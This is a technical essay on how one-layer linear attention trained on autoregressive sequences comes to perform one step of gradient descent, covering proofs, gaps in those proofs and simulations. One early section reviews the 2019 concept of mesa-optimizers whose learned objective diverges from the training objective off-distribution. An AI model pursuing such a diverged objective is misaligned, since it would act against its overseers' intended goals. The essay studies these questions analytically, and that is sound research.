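# Mesa-optimization in autoregressively trained linear transformers: when it emerges and how well it predicts

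## The question, the sequences and the model

Mesa-optimization is optimization carried out inside a trained model by a procedure it learned in training, not one a programmer wrote. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that it arises in one small, fully specified case. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified part of the transformer architecture behind today's language models. It is trained to predict the next vector in a sequence where one matrix turns each vector into the next. If the random first vector satisfies a condition on its moments (the averages of powers and products of its coordinates), the trained model's predictions equal those made by taking one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem, with the sequence so far as data. They also proved that this single step often predicts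 badly, even with unlimited context.

This small case matters because of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt its predictions to information in its input sequence while its weights stay fixed. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually respond in French. Training on next-token prediction produces this ability, but it is much less clear why. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists the emulation of gradient descent among the theoretical accounts. Other researchers have explained in-context learning as inference over a topic model that the network learned implicitly during training, or as a form of kernel regression.

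The gradient-descent account is called the mesa-optimization hypothesis. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) propose that training a transformer to predict the next token installs a gradient-based learning algorithm in its forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. Under this hypothesis, the network fits a small model to the tokens as they arrive and uses it to predict the next one. The small model's parameters are stored in the network's activations and last only as long as the sequence does. An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), made a similar case for linear regression, but there the training task was to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, so it required in-context learning.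 The 2023 paper examined whether the same mechanism emerges when the model is trained only to predict the next token.

### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a discussion of AI safety that predates this literature and used the term more broadly. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". When a training process, the base optimizer, finds a model that is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. They worried that the mesa-objective might match the training objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. For example,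 an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might have learned to reach red things instead.

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it implements, so behaviour alone can't show whether it is one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search, so it is not an optimizer.

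Von Oswald and colleagues adopted the term "mesa-optimization" but gave it a much more specific meaning. Their inner process is gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model that predicts each token in the context from the one before. They kept the prefix "mesa" to stress that the process comes from training rather than being built into the architecture. Zheng and colleagues follow this usage.

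In the discussion under an Alignment Forum post about the 2022 regression paper, the commenter nostalgebraist argued that a process like that is not an optimizer in Hubinger's sense. Some programs can take a function and compute its derivative, while others compute one fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of something. Nostalgebraist put these transformers in the second group, because they cannot take gradients in general and could not be switched to a different loss, such as the sum of absolute errors. If computing a fixed formula of this kind were enough to make a program an optimizer, nostalgebraist argued, every program would be one, since for any program one can invent a function that is maximal when the program does exactly what it does. Nostalgebraist did allow that the claim that the transformers perform "gradient descent on squared error" has content if the phrase is read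 as the name of one specific computation.

The post's author thought it sensible to require that an optimizer be retargetable, but was unsure what would count. For example, a circuit might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or depending on a parameter inside the network, and the author didn't know whether either would qualify. The author suspected there may be no clear cutoff, as with "agent" and other terms in the field.

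The objection looks right as a point about Hubinger's definition, and it also applies to the layer that Zheng and colleagues study. That layer takes one step, from a fixed starting point, on a loss that appears nowhere in its weights, and calling this a search is a stretch. The LessWrong essay *Gradient descent in activation space* argues that a one-layer linear transformer is also equivalent to a matrix multiplication, so its agreement with a gradient step on a linear model is nearly guaranteed. The equivalence holds once the context is fixed, because the prediction is then some matrix times the current token. But that matrix could depend on the context in many ways.

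That dependence can be determined mathematically. One can ask whether training leads to weights that compute exactly this gradient step, for which data it does so, and whether the step then gives the right answer. These questions can be answered without deciding whether "optimizer" is the right word. They also bear on the first question of the 2019 paper, under what circumstances learned algorithms will be optimizers, though for a much more limited kind of optimizer than the paper was about.

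### The sequences

Each sequence consists of vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ with $d$ coordinates, and each of these vectors is a token. The first token $x_1$ comes from some probability distribution, which Zheng and colleagues vary. Every later token follows from the rule

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t .$$

The transition matrix $W$ is diagonal, with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ that are complex numbers of absolute value 1. For each sequence, $W$ is drawn uniformly at random from all such matrices and stays fixed throughout. The sequences contain no noise.

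Multiplying by a complex number of absolute value 1 is a rotation, so each coordinate moves around a circle at its own constant rate, and long sequences don't grow without bound or shrink to zero. Because $W$ differs from sequence to sequence, no fixed set of weights can store it. A model that predicts well has to work out $W$ from the context, which makes this an in-context learning task.

The task is easy for a predictor that can divide, because with a diagonal $W$ and no noise, the ratio $x_{2,j}/x_{1,j}$ gives $\lambda_j$, provided $x_{1,j}$ is not zero. A more general method is to use ordinary least squares (OLS) to find the matrix that minimizes the summed squared error of predicting each token from its predecessor, and then apply that matrix to the latest token. Zheng and colleagues explain in their conference slides that they chose this data process because the OLS method is the optimal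 predictor for it, which gives a known target to compare with what the trained transformer learns.

In the regression tasks of earlier theory, the prompt contains independent inputs paired with their labels, and the model answers one query at the end. In this setup, the model predicts the next token at every position, so each token serves as both the label for the previous one and the input for the next prediction. The tokens in a sequence are all generated from the same $x_1$ and $W$, so the proofs can't rely on the independence that simplified the regression calculations.

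*How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of process, offers weak evidence that such sequences resemble text. It cut the GPT-2 embeddings of *Moby Dick* into runs of five tokens and fitted a matrix $W$ to each run, then repeated this with the tokens shuffled. The shuffled text gave about four times as many runs that no $W$ fitted exactly. The evidence is weak because the embeddings have 1,280 dimensions, so a matrix can fit almost any five vectors. The failures come mainly from runs where the same token occurs twice with different neighbours. The process is best treated as a test bed in which everything can be calculated.

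### The layer

In ordinary attention, a layer compares the current token with each token up to that point, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax), and adds up transformed copies of the tokens with those weights. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores, which can be negative or large. Write $e_1, \dots, e_t$ for the tokens as the layer receives them and $E_t$ for the matrix that has them as columns. The output at position $t$ is

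$$f_t = e_t + W^{PV} E_t \, \frac{E_t^{*} W^{KQ} e_t}{t-1},$$

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose (for real numbers, the plain transpose). The matrix $W^{KQ}$ merges the usual key and query matrices and controls the scores. The matrix $W^{PV}$ merges the value and projection matrices and controls what each token contributes to the sum. The name "linear" is a little misleading, since the tokens enter the sum three times over, once in the contribution and twice in the score.

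The layer does not receive the bare vectors. Each token has three parts,

$$e_t = (0,\; x_t,\; x_{t-1}),$$

with $x_0 = 0$. The empty first slot is where the prediction will appear: the first $d$ coordinates of $f_t$ are the model's guess $\hat y_t$ for $x_{t+1}$. The third slot is there because attention handles tokens one at a time. To learn how $x_{t-1}$ turns into $x_t$, the layer needs to find both in the same place.

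This format makes the layer's task much easier, and Sander and colleagues call it a strong assumption that earlier layers would produce it. Two results suggest they can. Sander and colleagues proved that a transformer with softmax attention can build such tokens from plain ones to any precision. Von Oswald and colleagues trained deep transformers on plain tokens alone and found that a linear readout of the first layer's output at position 50 recovers token 49 almost perfectly. For fully observed linear sequences, the readout quickly becomes less accurate for earlier tokens, which is consistent with a mechanism that does little more than combine neighbouring tokens.

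Training minimizes the average squared error of the guesses,

$$L = \sum_{t=2}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 \|\hat y_t - x_{t+1}\|^2\right],$$

where the average runs over the random $x_1$ and $W$. The sum starts at $t=2$ because $x_1$ alone carries no information about $W$.

Each of the two weight matrices splits into nine $d \times d$ blocks, one for every pair of slots. Only six of the eighteen blocks can affect the prediction, because the others multiply the empty slot or write to a slot that is never read. The gradient-descent construction needs only two of the six: $W^{KQ}_{32}$, which links the second slot of the current token to the third slot of the tokens it is compared with, and $W^{PV}_{12}$, which copies the second slot into the first.

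### Why the output is a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make this layer perform gradient descent. In the form relevant here, $W^{KQ}_{32} = aI$, $W^{PV}_{12} = bI$ and every other block is zero, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ and $b$ are scalars.

Start with the scores. The matrix $W^{KQ}$ takes the current token $(0, x_t, x_{t-1})$ to $(0, 0, a x_t)$. Its inner product with an earlier token $e_i = (0, x_i, x_{i-1})$ is therefore $a\,x_{i-1}^{*}x_t$, which measures how well the *predecessor* stored in $e_i$ lines up with the current vector. Next, the contributions: $W^{PV}$ takes $e_i$ to $(b x_i, 0, 0)$, which is the vector that followed that predecessor. So the layer looks for moments in the past that resembled the present and adds up what came after them, in proportion to the resemblance:

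$$\hat y_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t} b\,x_i \cdot a\,x_{i-1}^{*}x_t = \frac{ab}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} x_{i+1}x_i^{*}\,x_t .$$

The second form drops the term with $x_0 = 0$ and shifts the index by one. The first slot of $e_t$ is empty, so the leading $e_t$ in the layer's output adds nothing.

Now forget the layer and consider the least-squares problem. Let $\Phi$ be a guess at the transition matrix. Its error on the context is

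$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\|x_{i+1} - \Phi x_i\|^2, \qquad \nabla L_t(\Phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}(x_{i+1} - \Phi x_i)\,x_i^{*}.$$

At $\Phi = 0$ the gradient is just $-\sum x_{i+1}x_i^{*}$. One step of gradient descent from there, with step size $\eta$, moves the guess to $\eta\sum x_{i+1}x_i^{*}$. Multiply by $x_t$ to get a prediction, set $\eta = ab/(t-1)$, and the result is the formula for $\hat y_t$, term for term. (Zheng and colleagues write $W$ for the guess as well as for the true matrix, so their "starting from $W = 0$" refers to the guess.)

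The original construction is slightly more general because it allows any starting guess $\Phi_0$. The first slot then holds the initial prediction $\Phi_0 x_t$ instead of zeros. Another block of $W^{PV}$, equal to $-\eta\Phi_0$, subtracts the starting guess's predictions, so the sum runs over prediction errors instead of raw tokens. This block is zero when $\Phi_0 = 0$. In both versions, the layer performs the step at all positions in parallel, and each position has its own least-squares problem over the tokens up to that point.

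A one-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. The 1×1 matrix $W = -1$ generates the sequence 2, −2, 2, so the true next token is −2. The layer's input tokens are (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 2) and (0, 2, −2). Multiplying their third slots by the current value 2 and by $a$ gives the scores $0$, $4a$ and $-4a$. Multiplying their second slots by $b$ gives the contributions $2b$, $-2b$ and $2b$. The sum of the contributions, weighted by the scores, is $-16ab$, and dividing by $t - 1 = 2$ gives a prediction of $-8ab$.

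The least-squares error of a guess $\Phi$ on the two pairs (2, −2) and (−2, 2) is $4(1+\Phi)^2$, which has slope 8 at $\Phi = 0$. A gradient step of size $ab/2$ from there moves the guess to $-4ab$, and multiplying by the current token gives $-8ab$ again. The prediction is correct when $ab = 1/4$. The step size is then 1/8, which moves the guess exactly to −1.

For the sequence 1, −1, 1, the same calculation gives a prediction of $-ab$, which is correct when $ab = 1$. In one dimension, the layer always outputs the true next token multiplied by $ab\,x_1^2$. Full least squares removes the factor $x_1^2$ by dividing by it, but a single gradient step cannot. A trained model uses the same value of $ab$ for all sequences, so its accuracy depends heavily on the distribution of the first token.

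### What was open

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that they are the best available to the layer, let alone that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues had experimental evidence, but no proof, that trained models behave this way.

Sander and colleagues proved which weights minimize the loss in a restricted setting. Their sequences always begin with the all-ones vector, as a kind of start-of-sentence marker, and $W$ is diagonal as above. They also restricted the model so that each block that may be nonzero is a multiple of the identity throughout training. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest when the layer performs one step of gradient descent from zero. They computed the step size, which for long sequences is close to $3/(2T_{\max})$, where $T_{\max}$ is the greatest context length in training. It shrinks as $T_{\max}$ grows because their layer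 does not divide by $t-1$, so the same step size has to work for both short and long contexts.

For this token format, that is a theorem about where the loss is lowest, and it leaves open whether gradient descent gets there. It might not, because $a$ and $b$ enter the prediction only through their product and the loss is not convex. At $a = b = 0$, for example, the gradient is zero although the model predicts only zeros. The restriction on the blocks also removes part of the problem, since a model free to use all its weights might reach a solution other than plain gradient descent. Fixing the first token at all ones also makes it impossible to study how that token's distribution affects the outcome.

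To address these gaps, Zheng and colleagues let $x_1$ be random, removed the requirement that the blocks stay diagonal during training, and followed the weights under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

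## How training arrives at one step of gradient descent

Zheng and colleagues proved that gradient flow trains the layer to perform one step of gradient descent, under assumptions that restrict the distribution of the first token and fix the pattern of the starting weights. Almost all of the weights keep their starting values throughout training, which leaves two numbers whose changes can be worked out by hand.

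### The condition on the first token

Write $x_{1,j}$ for the $j$-th coordinate of the first token. The emergence condition concerns products of powers of up to four different coordinates, such as $x_{1,1}x_{1,2}$ or $x_{1,1}x_{1,2}^2x_{1,3}^4$. Whenever some coordinate appears to the first power, the product must average to zero. In addition, three moments must be finite and the same for every coordinate $j$:

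$$\kappa_1 = \mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}^4], \qquad \kappa_2 = \mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}^6], \qquad \kappa_3 = \sum_{r\neq j}\mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}^2x_{1,r}^4].$$

Any first token with independent, identically distributed coordinates, zero mean and finite moments satisfies this. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the coordinate that appears to the first power makes the whole product average to zero. Gaussian coordinates with variance $\sigma^2$ are the standard example, with $\kappa_1 = 3\sigma^4$, $\kappa_2 = 15\sigma^6$ and $\kappa_3 = 3(d-1)\sigma^6$. Independence isn't necessary, since a first token with a single non-zero coordinate, placed at random and equal to $c$ or $-c$ with equal probability, also qualifies. A first token fixed at all ones does not qualify, because every product averages to 1.

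The condition looks odd on its own because Zheng and colleagues could see which moments had to be zero only after they had derived the gradients.

### The starting weights

At the start of training, $W^{KQ}_{32} = a_0 I$, $W^{PV}_{12} = b_0 I$, and every other block is zero. Zheng and colleagues call this diagonal initialization. It constrains the blocks only at the start of training, so the proof has to show that they stay diagonal.

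The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, because weights of this form already compute a gradient step, with step size $a_0b_0/(t-1)$ at position $t$. Within the theorem, training only has to keep the pattern intact and correct the step size, not discover gradient descent, so "emergence" is a strong word for this process.

This proof builds on a regression result from *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023), in which training has more to learn. The paper studies a linear attention layer that sees independent Gaussian inputs with their labels and predicts the label of one further input. The layer's key-query block starts at $\sigma\Theta\Theta^\top$, where $\Theta$ can be almost any matrix scaled so that $\Theta\Theta^\top$ has norm 1. Gradient flow turns that block into a multiple of $\Gamma^{-1}$, where $\Gamma$ is close to the covariance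 matrix of the inputs when prompts are long, so training finds the matrix as well as its scale. The paper also proves that the end point minimizes the loss over all weights, which Zheng and colleagues do not prove for their end point.

### From six blocks to two numbers

Four of the six blocks that can affect the prediction start at zero. Zheng and colleagues compute the gradients term by term to show that these blocks stay zero. A symmetry argument is a shorter way to show this. Multiplying the transition matrix $W$ by $e^{i\theta}$ rotates all its entries by the same angle. This leaves the distribution of $W$ unchanged, because its entries are uniform on the circle, but multiplies the true next token $x_{t+1} = W^t x_1$ by $e^{i\theta t}$.

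Together, the two blocks that start non-zero produce terms of the form $x_{i+1}x_i^{*}x_t$, which have the same factor. Every other pairing of a value block with a key-query block gives a lower power, such as $e^{i\theta(t-1)}$ for terms of the form $x_i x_i^{*}x_t$. Averaged over $\theta$, these lower-power terms are uncorrelated with both the true next token and the model's current prediction. A small change in any of the four blocks therefore does not change the loss to first order, so gradient flow never moves them. This part of the argument uses only the randomness of $W$ and holds for any first token.

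The emergence condition keeps the off-diagonal entries of the remaining two blocks at zero. An off-diagonal entry of $W^{PV}_{12}$ would mix the history of coordinate $l$ into the prediction for coordinate $j$. Its gradient contains averages such as $\mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}x_{1,l}x_{1,r}^2]$ with $j \neq l$, which are zero under the condition. The same happens in $W^{KQ}_{32}$. Since the moments $\kappa_1$, $\kappa_2$ and $\kappa_3$ do not depend on the coordinate, the diagonal entries within each block receive equal gradients and remain equal.

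This step has a gap. The gradients also contain $\mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}^3x_{1,l}^3]$, in which neither coordinate appears to the first power. The proof sets this term to zero along with the rest, but the condition as worded doesn't cover it, and the randomness of $W$ doesn't cancel it. (The paper's appendix includes the surviving term for all-ones first tokens, where this average is 1.) With independent coordinates, the average equals the square of the third moment, which is zero for Gaussians and other symmetric distributions. It is not zero for a skewed distribution, such as that of an exponential variable with its mean subtracted, and training would then push the weights off the diagonal.

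Adding the requirement $\mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}^3x_{1,l}^3] = 0$ for $j\neq l$ to the emergence condition fixes this, and from here on the condition includes it. Both distributions that Zheng and colleagues simulated under the original condition satisfy the added requirement. The stray term also has a factor $1/(t-1)$ that the main diagonal terms lack, so its influence should be weak in long sequences.

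Then every weight that starts at zero has zero gradient as long as the other weights keep their form, so the flow never leaves this pattern. Only two parameters remain, the value $a$ on the diagonal of $W^{KQ}_{32}$ and the value $b$ on the diagonal of $W^{PV}_{12}$.

### The two equations

For weights of this form, the prediction for coordinate $j$ splits into two parts:

$$\hat y_{t,j} = ab\,x_{1,j}^2\,x_{t+1,j} \;+\; \frac{ab}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\sum_{r\neq j}\lambda_j^{i}\lambda_r^{t-i}\,x_{1,j}x_{1,r}^2 .$$

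The first part is the true next value multiplied by $ab\,x_{1,j}^2$. The second is interference from the other coordinates, which rotate at unrelated speeds, so their contributions partly cancel. The mean square of the interference is $(ab)^2\kappa_3/(t-1)$, which shrinks as the context grows.

Squaring the error, averaging and adding up the positions gives a quadratic in the product $ab$. Its coefficients are

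$$c_1 = (T-2)\kappa_2 + \kappa_3\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac{1}{t-1}, \qquad c_2 = (T-2)\kappa_1 .$$

With $\tau$ for training time, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = b\,(c_2 - c_1ab), \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = a\,(c_2 - c_1ab).$$

These are also the equations of gradient flow on a simpler function, the surrogate loss

$$\tilde\ell(a,b) = \frac{(c_2 - c_1ab)^2}{2c_1},$$

which is zero exactly when $ab = c_2/c_1$. The surrogate is the real loss per coordinate, restricted to this family of weights, minus a constant.

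### Convergence without convexity

The surrogate is not convex, so convexity cannot rule out gradient flow getting stuck away from a minimum. Its minima form a hyperbola with two branches, one where $a$ and $b$ are both positive and one where both are negative. The origin is halfway between any point on one branch and its mirror image on the other, and the loss is higher there than at either point.

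Zheng and colleagues get around this with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which bounds the squared length of the gradient from below by a multiple of the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. If the multiple stays above some positive number, the gradient can vanish only at a minimum, and gradient flow shrinks the excess loss exponentially. Convexity plays no part. For the surrogate, the relation holds as an equality:

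$$\left(\frac{\partial\tilde\ell}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial\tilde\ell}{\partial b}\right)^2 = 2c_1(a^2+b^2)\,\tilde\ell .$$

The multiple in this inequality is $2c_1(a^2+b^2)$, which shrinks to zero as the weights approach the origin. The published proof infers convergence directly from this inequality, but the argument also requires the weights to stay away from the origin, and this fails for one family of starting points.

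Multiplying the first equation by $a$ and the second by $b$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its initial value throughout training. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ differ in absolute value, $a^2+b^2$ never falls below $|a_0^2-b_0^2|$, so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2c_1|a_0^2-b_0^2|\tau}$. If $a_0 = b_0 \neq 0$, the two numbers remain equal and move steadily to $\sqrt{c_2/c_1}$, or to its negative if they started negative.

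The remaining case is $a_0 = -b_0$. The two numbers then remain opposite, and the first equation becomes $da/d\tau = -a(c_2 + c_1a^2)$, which drives both to zero. The trained model therefore predicts zeros for every sequence. The theorem allows any $a_0$ and $b_0$, so it needs to exclude this case, including $a_0 = b_0 = 0$. The origin is a saddle point, so even the slightest imbalance between $|a_0|$ and $|b_0|$ lets the weights escape. In the regression setting, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett avoid this case by assuming that both factors start positive, and their theorem puts an explicit upper bound on the starting scale.

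The conserved quantity also determines where training ends up from each starting point. The table gives end points calculated from the equations for Gaussian first tokens with unit variance, $d = 5$ and $T = 100$.

| Start $(a_0, b_0)$ | $a^2-b^2$ | End $(a, b)$ | Final $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (0.438, 0.438) | 0.192 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | −2 | (0.135, 1.421) | 0.192 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (0.438, 0.438) | 0.192 |
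| (1, −0.9) | 0.19 | (0.556, 0.345) | 0.192 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the fourth row, $b$ starts negative, passes through zero and ends positive. In the last row, $a_0$ and $b_0$ have equal absolute values. If either absolute value had been even slightly larger than the other, the final $ab$ would have been 0.192 there too.

### The learned step size

The main theorem of Zheng and colleagues collects these steps. Under the emergence condition and diagonal initialization, gradient flow converges to $W^{KQ}_{32} = aI$ and $W^{PV}_{12} = bI$, with the other relevant blocks at zero and

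$$ab = \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2 + \dfrac{\kappa_3}{T-2}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac{1}{t-1}} .$$

As a corollary, at position $t$ the trained layer takes one gradient step of size $ab/(t-1)$ on the least-squares error of the context, starting from the zero matrix.

For Gaussian first tokens with unit variance and $d=5$, the moments are $\kappa_1 = 3$, $\kappa_2 = 15$ and $\kappa_3 = 12$. At $T = 100$ the sum is about 5.167, so the denominator is $15 + 12 \times 5.167/98 \approx 15.63$ and $ab \approx 0.192$. At $T = 5$ the sum is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13$, the denominator is about 22.33, and $ab \approx 0.134$. As $T$ grows, the interference term goes to zero and $ab$ tends to $\kappa_1/\kappa_2 = 0.2$.

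Short training sequences thus lead to a smaller step, because a larger step would also amplify the interference. More coordinates also make the step smaller. With $d = 100$ and $T = 100$, the formula gives a step of about 0.098, half the long-sequence value.

The single product $ab$ is also a compromise between positions. If each position could have its own value, the best one for these Gaussian tokens with $d=5$ would be $3/(15 + 12/(t-1))$, which is 0.111 at $t=2$ and 0.198 at $t=99$. Dividing by $t-1$ removes most, but not all, of the dependence on context length. The trained layer therefore takes steps that are too large early in a sequence and slightly too small near its end.

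### Simulations from diagonal starts

Zheng and colleagues checked the formula numerically with ordinary gradient descent. They trained on 10,000 sequences with $d = 5$ and $T = 100$ for 200 epochs (passes through the data), starting from $(0.1, 0.1)$, $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(2, 2)$. For Gaussian first tokens with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, 1 and 2, $ab$ converged to about $1/(5\sigma^2)$ from every starting point. For first tokens with a single non-zero coordinate $\pm c$, there is no interference and the formula gives $1/c^2$ at any sequence length. In the experiments, $ab$ converged to that value for $c = 0.5$, 1 and 2.

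The long sequences are a weak test of the full formula, since 0.192 and the limiting value of 0.2 differ by only 4 percent. A run with $T = 5$ and unit variance is a stronger test, because the interference term lowers the prediction from 0.2 to 0.134. In that run, $ab$ converged to 0.134.

The experiments all used one random seed, and the paper gives no error bars. This matters less than usual because the theorem already proves what happens from diagonal starts, and the runs mainly check that finite steps and a finite training set don't change the outcome. By the conservation law, $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(2, 2)$ should lead to the same end point, so the three starts test fewer cases than they seem to. None of them has $a_0$ and $b_0$ of opposite sign, so none could have revealed the exception.

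### Starting from random weights

It matters more whether training finds the pattern when the starting weights don't contain it. To test this, Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with all weights drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. They did this for Gaussian first tokens with unit variance and for single-coordinate first tokens with $c=1$.

The trained weights had the same diagonal structure, with large entries on the diagonals of $W^{KQ}_{32}$ and $W^{PV}_{12}$ and little elsewhere. The entries along each diagonal were no longer equal, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as gradient descent with a different learning rate for each dimension. The test results matched those from diagonal initialization, including the failure to predict the next token when the first token was Gaussian.

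A calculation from the loss suggests why. While all weights are small, growth comes from whatever correlates the prediction with the true next token. Each term in the prediction multiplies one entry of $W^{PV}$ by one entry of $W^{KQ}$. Under the emergence condition, nearly all of these products have zero average correlation with the target. The exceptions pair the $j$-th diagonal entry $b_j$ of $W^{PV}_{12}$ with the $j$-th diagonal entry $a_j$ of $W^{KQ}_{32}$. Early in training each such pair follows

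$$\frac{da_j}{d\tau} \approx c_2b_j, \qquad \frac{db_j}{d\tau} \approx c_2a_j,$$

so the sum $a_j + b_j$ grows exponentially and the difference decays, while no other weight grows at this order.

The sign of the initial sum would decide whether a pair ends up positive or negative. The diagonal entries could then differ while the products $a_jb_j$, which set how strongly each coordinate's own history counts, came out nearly the same. This fits both the unequal entries and the unchanged test results. The effective learning rates would also differ less than the entries do. The calculation covers only the early phase and does not prove that training from random weights converges.

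These runs are the main evidence for the claim that training produces the mesa-optimizer rather than preserving it. There are few of them, and each used only five coordinates and one layer, but the outcome was the same at all three scales of the starting weights.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that a tractable analysis may require an assumption like theirs, and they leave random initialization to future work. Related theory still restricts the initial weights. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) initializes the query and key matrices to a small multiple of the identity, which keeps their principal directions fixed during training. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves convergence for linear attention only when the weights start near the optimum.

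Zheng and colleagues train the merged matrix $W^{KQ}$, whereas practical transformers train the key and query matrices separately. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), an earlier comparison for linear attention found that the two approaches can lead to markedly different learning trajectories. The two equations above describe only the merged version.

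## What training finds when the condition fails

The convergence theorem does not cover first tokens that violate the emergence condition. Zheng and colleagues analysed one of these, the fixed all-ones first token used by Sander and colleagues, and proved that training with it does not end in plain one-step gradient descent.

### Where the diagonal pattern breaks

Suppose the layer has already reached the one-step form, with $W^{KQ}_{32} = aI$, $W^{PV}_{12} = bI$ and the other relevant blocks at zero. Under the emergence condition, the off-diagonal entries of these two blocks have zero gradient. With an all-ones first token, each off-diagonal entry of $W^{PV}_{12}$ instead has the gradient

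$$a^2b\,h, \qquad h = \sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac{1}{t-1},$$

and each off-diagonal entry of $W^{KQ}_{32}$ has the gradient

$$b\left[ab\left(2h + (d-2)\,h_2\right) - h\right], \qquad h_2 = \sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac{1}{(t-1)^2}.$$

The expression $a^2b\,h$ is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero. Gradient flow can converge only to a point where every gradient is zero, so it cannot converge to a one-step solution, except trivially at the origin, where the layer predicts only zeros. This is Proposition 4.2 of the paper, and it holds for any starting weights. It does not identify where the weights end up or prove that they converge at all.

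The gradient on $W^{PV}_{12}$ arises because the predictions for the two coordinates share an error. In the prediction for coordinate $j$, the interference from coordinate $l$ is proportional to the sum of $\lambda_j^i\lambda_l^{t-i}$ over $i$ from 1 to $t-1$. The interference from $j$ in the prediction for $l$ is the same sum in reverse order, so the two errors are identical. A negative off-diagonal entry cancels some of this error by subtracting a little of one prediction from the other. The entry has to stay small because the subtraction also brings in the other coordinate's signal.

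When the first token is random, the two errors contain the factors $x_{1,j}x_{1,l}^2$ and $x_{1,l}x_{1,j}^2$. The average product of these factors is $\mathbb{E}[x_{1,j}^3x_{1,l}^3]$, the moment missing from the original wording of the emergence condition. Giving each coordinate of the all-ones vector its own random sign makes this average zero and satisfies the whole condition. The two errors then have the same sign half the time and opposite signs otherwise, so a fixed subtraction gains nothing on average. The all-ones token therefore fails because its coordinates always agree in sign, not because of their size.

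### Training with a mask

Zheng and colleagues also considered what happens if the off-diagonal gradients of the two blocks are set to zero by hand throughout training. In this case (their Theorem 4.3), gradient flow from a diagonal start does reach one step of gradient descent, with

$$ab = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d-1}{T-2}\displaystyle\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\frac{1}{t-1}} .$$

For $d = 5$ and $T = 100$, this gives $ab \approx 0.83$. The expression is the earlier formula for the learned step size with $\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 = 1$ and $\kappa_3 = d-1$. Tokens with independent random signs have the same three moments, so they give the same value without a mask.

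Sander and colleagues showed that a gradient step minimizes the loss among layers restricted to diagonal blocks. Theorem 4.3 shows that gradient flow finds such a solution, again provided that $a_0 \neq -b_0$. But ordinary training does not include the mask, which prevents the layer from using the off-diagonal entries to reduce its error. The masked solution has a mean squared error per coordinate of $1 - ab$, or about 0.17, compared with 1 for a constant prediction of zero.

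### Training without a mask

In simulations without the mask, started from several diagonal initializations, both blocks converged to dense matrices (matrices with few zero entries) with strong diagonals. The other four blocks converged to zero. Writing $W_1$ for the final $W^{KQ}_{32}$ and $W_2$ for the final $W^{PV}_{12}$, the layer's prediction is

$$\hat y_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\,W_2\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}x_i^{*}\right)W_1\,x_t .$$

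The sum in brackets is the negative gradient of the least-squares error at the zero matrix. The layer therefore multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix on each side before taking a step. This is a form of preconditioned gradient descent that Zheng and colleagues call "somewhat preconditioned gradient descent". By analogy with results on regression, they conjecture that training leads to something similar in other cases where the condition fails. Their evidence is the all-ones simulation.

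Part of the conjecture follows from the earlier symmetry argument. From a diagonal start, the other four blocks stay at zero for any first token, so the prediction always has the form above. The label "preconditioned" is weak because any pair of matrices would fit it. Whether the weights converge, and to which matrices, is harder to determine, and the simulation shows this for only one first token.

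When the first token is all ones, symmetry narrows the possibilities further. Reordering the coordinates changes neither the first token nor the distribution of $W$. So if training starts from a diagonal initialization, all diagonal entries within a block stay equal to each other, as do all off-diagonal entries, which leaves four numbers.

Minimizing the loss over these four numbers for $d = 5$ and $T = 100$ gives off-diagonal entries with the opposite sign to the diagonal ones and about 3 percent of their size in $W^{PV}_{12}$ and 5 percent in $W^{KQ}_{32}$. The mean squared error falls by about a tenth, from 0.17 to 0.16. This calculation does not prove that training reaches that minimum, but it fits the strong diagonals in the simulation.

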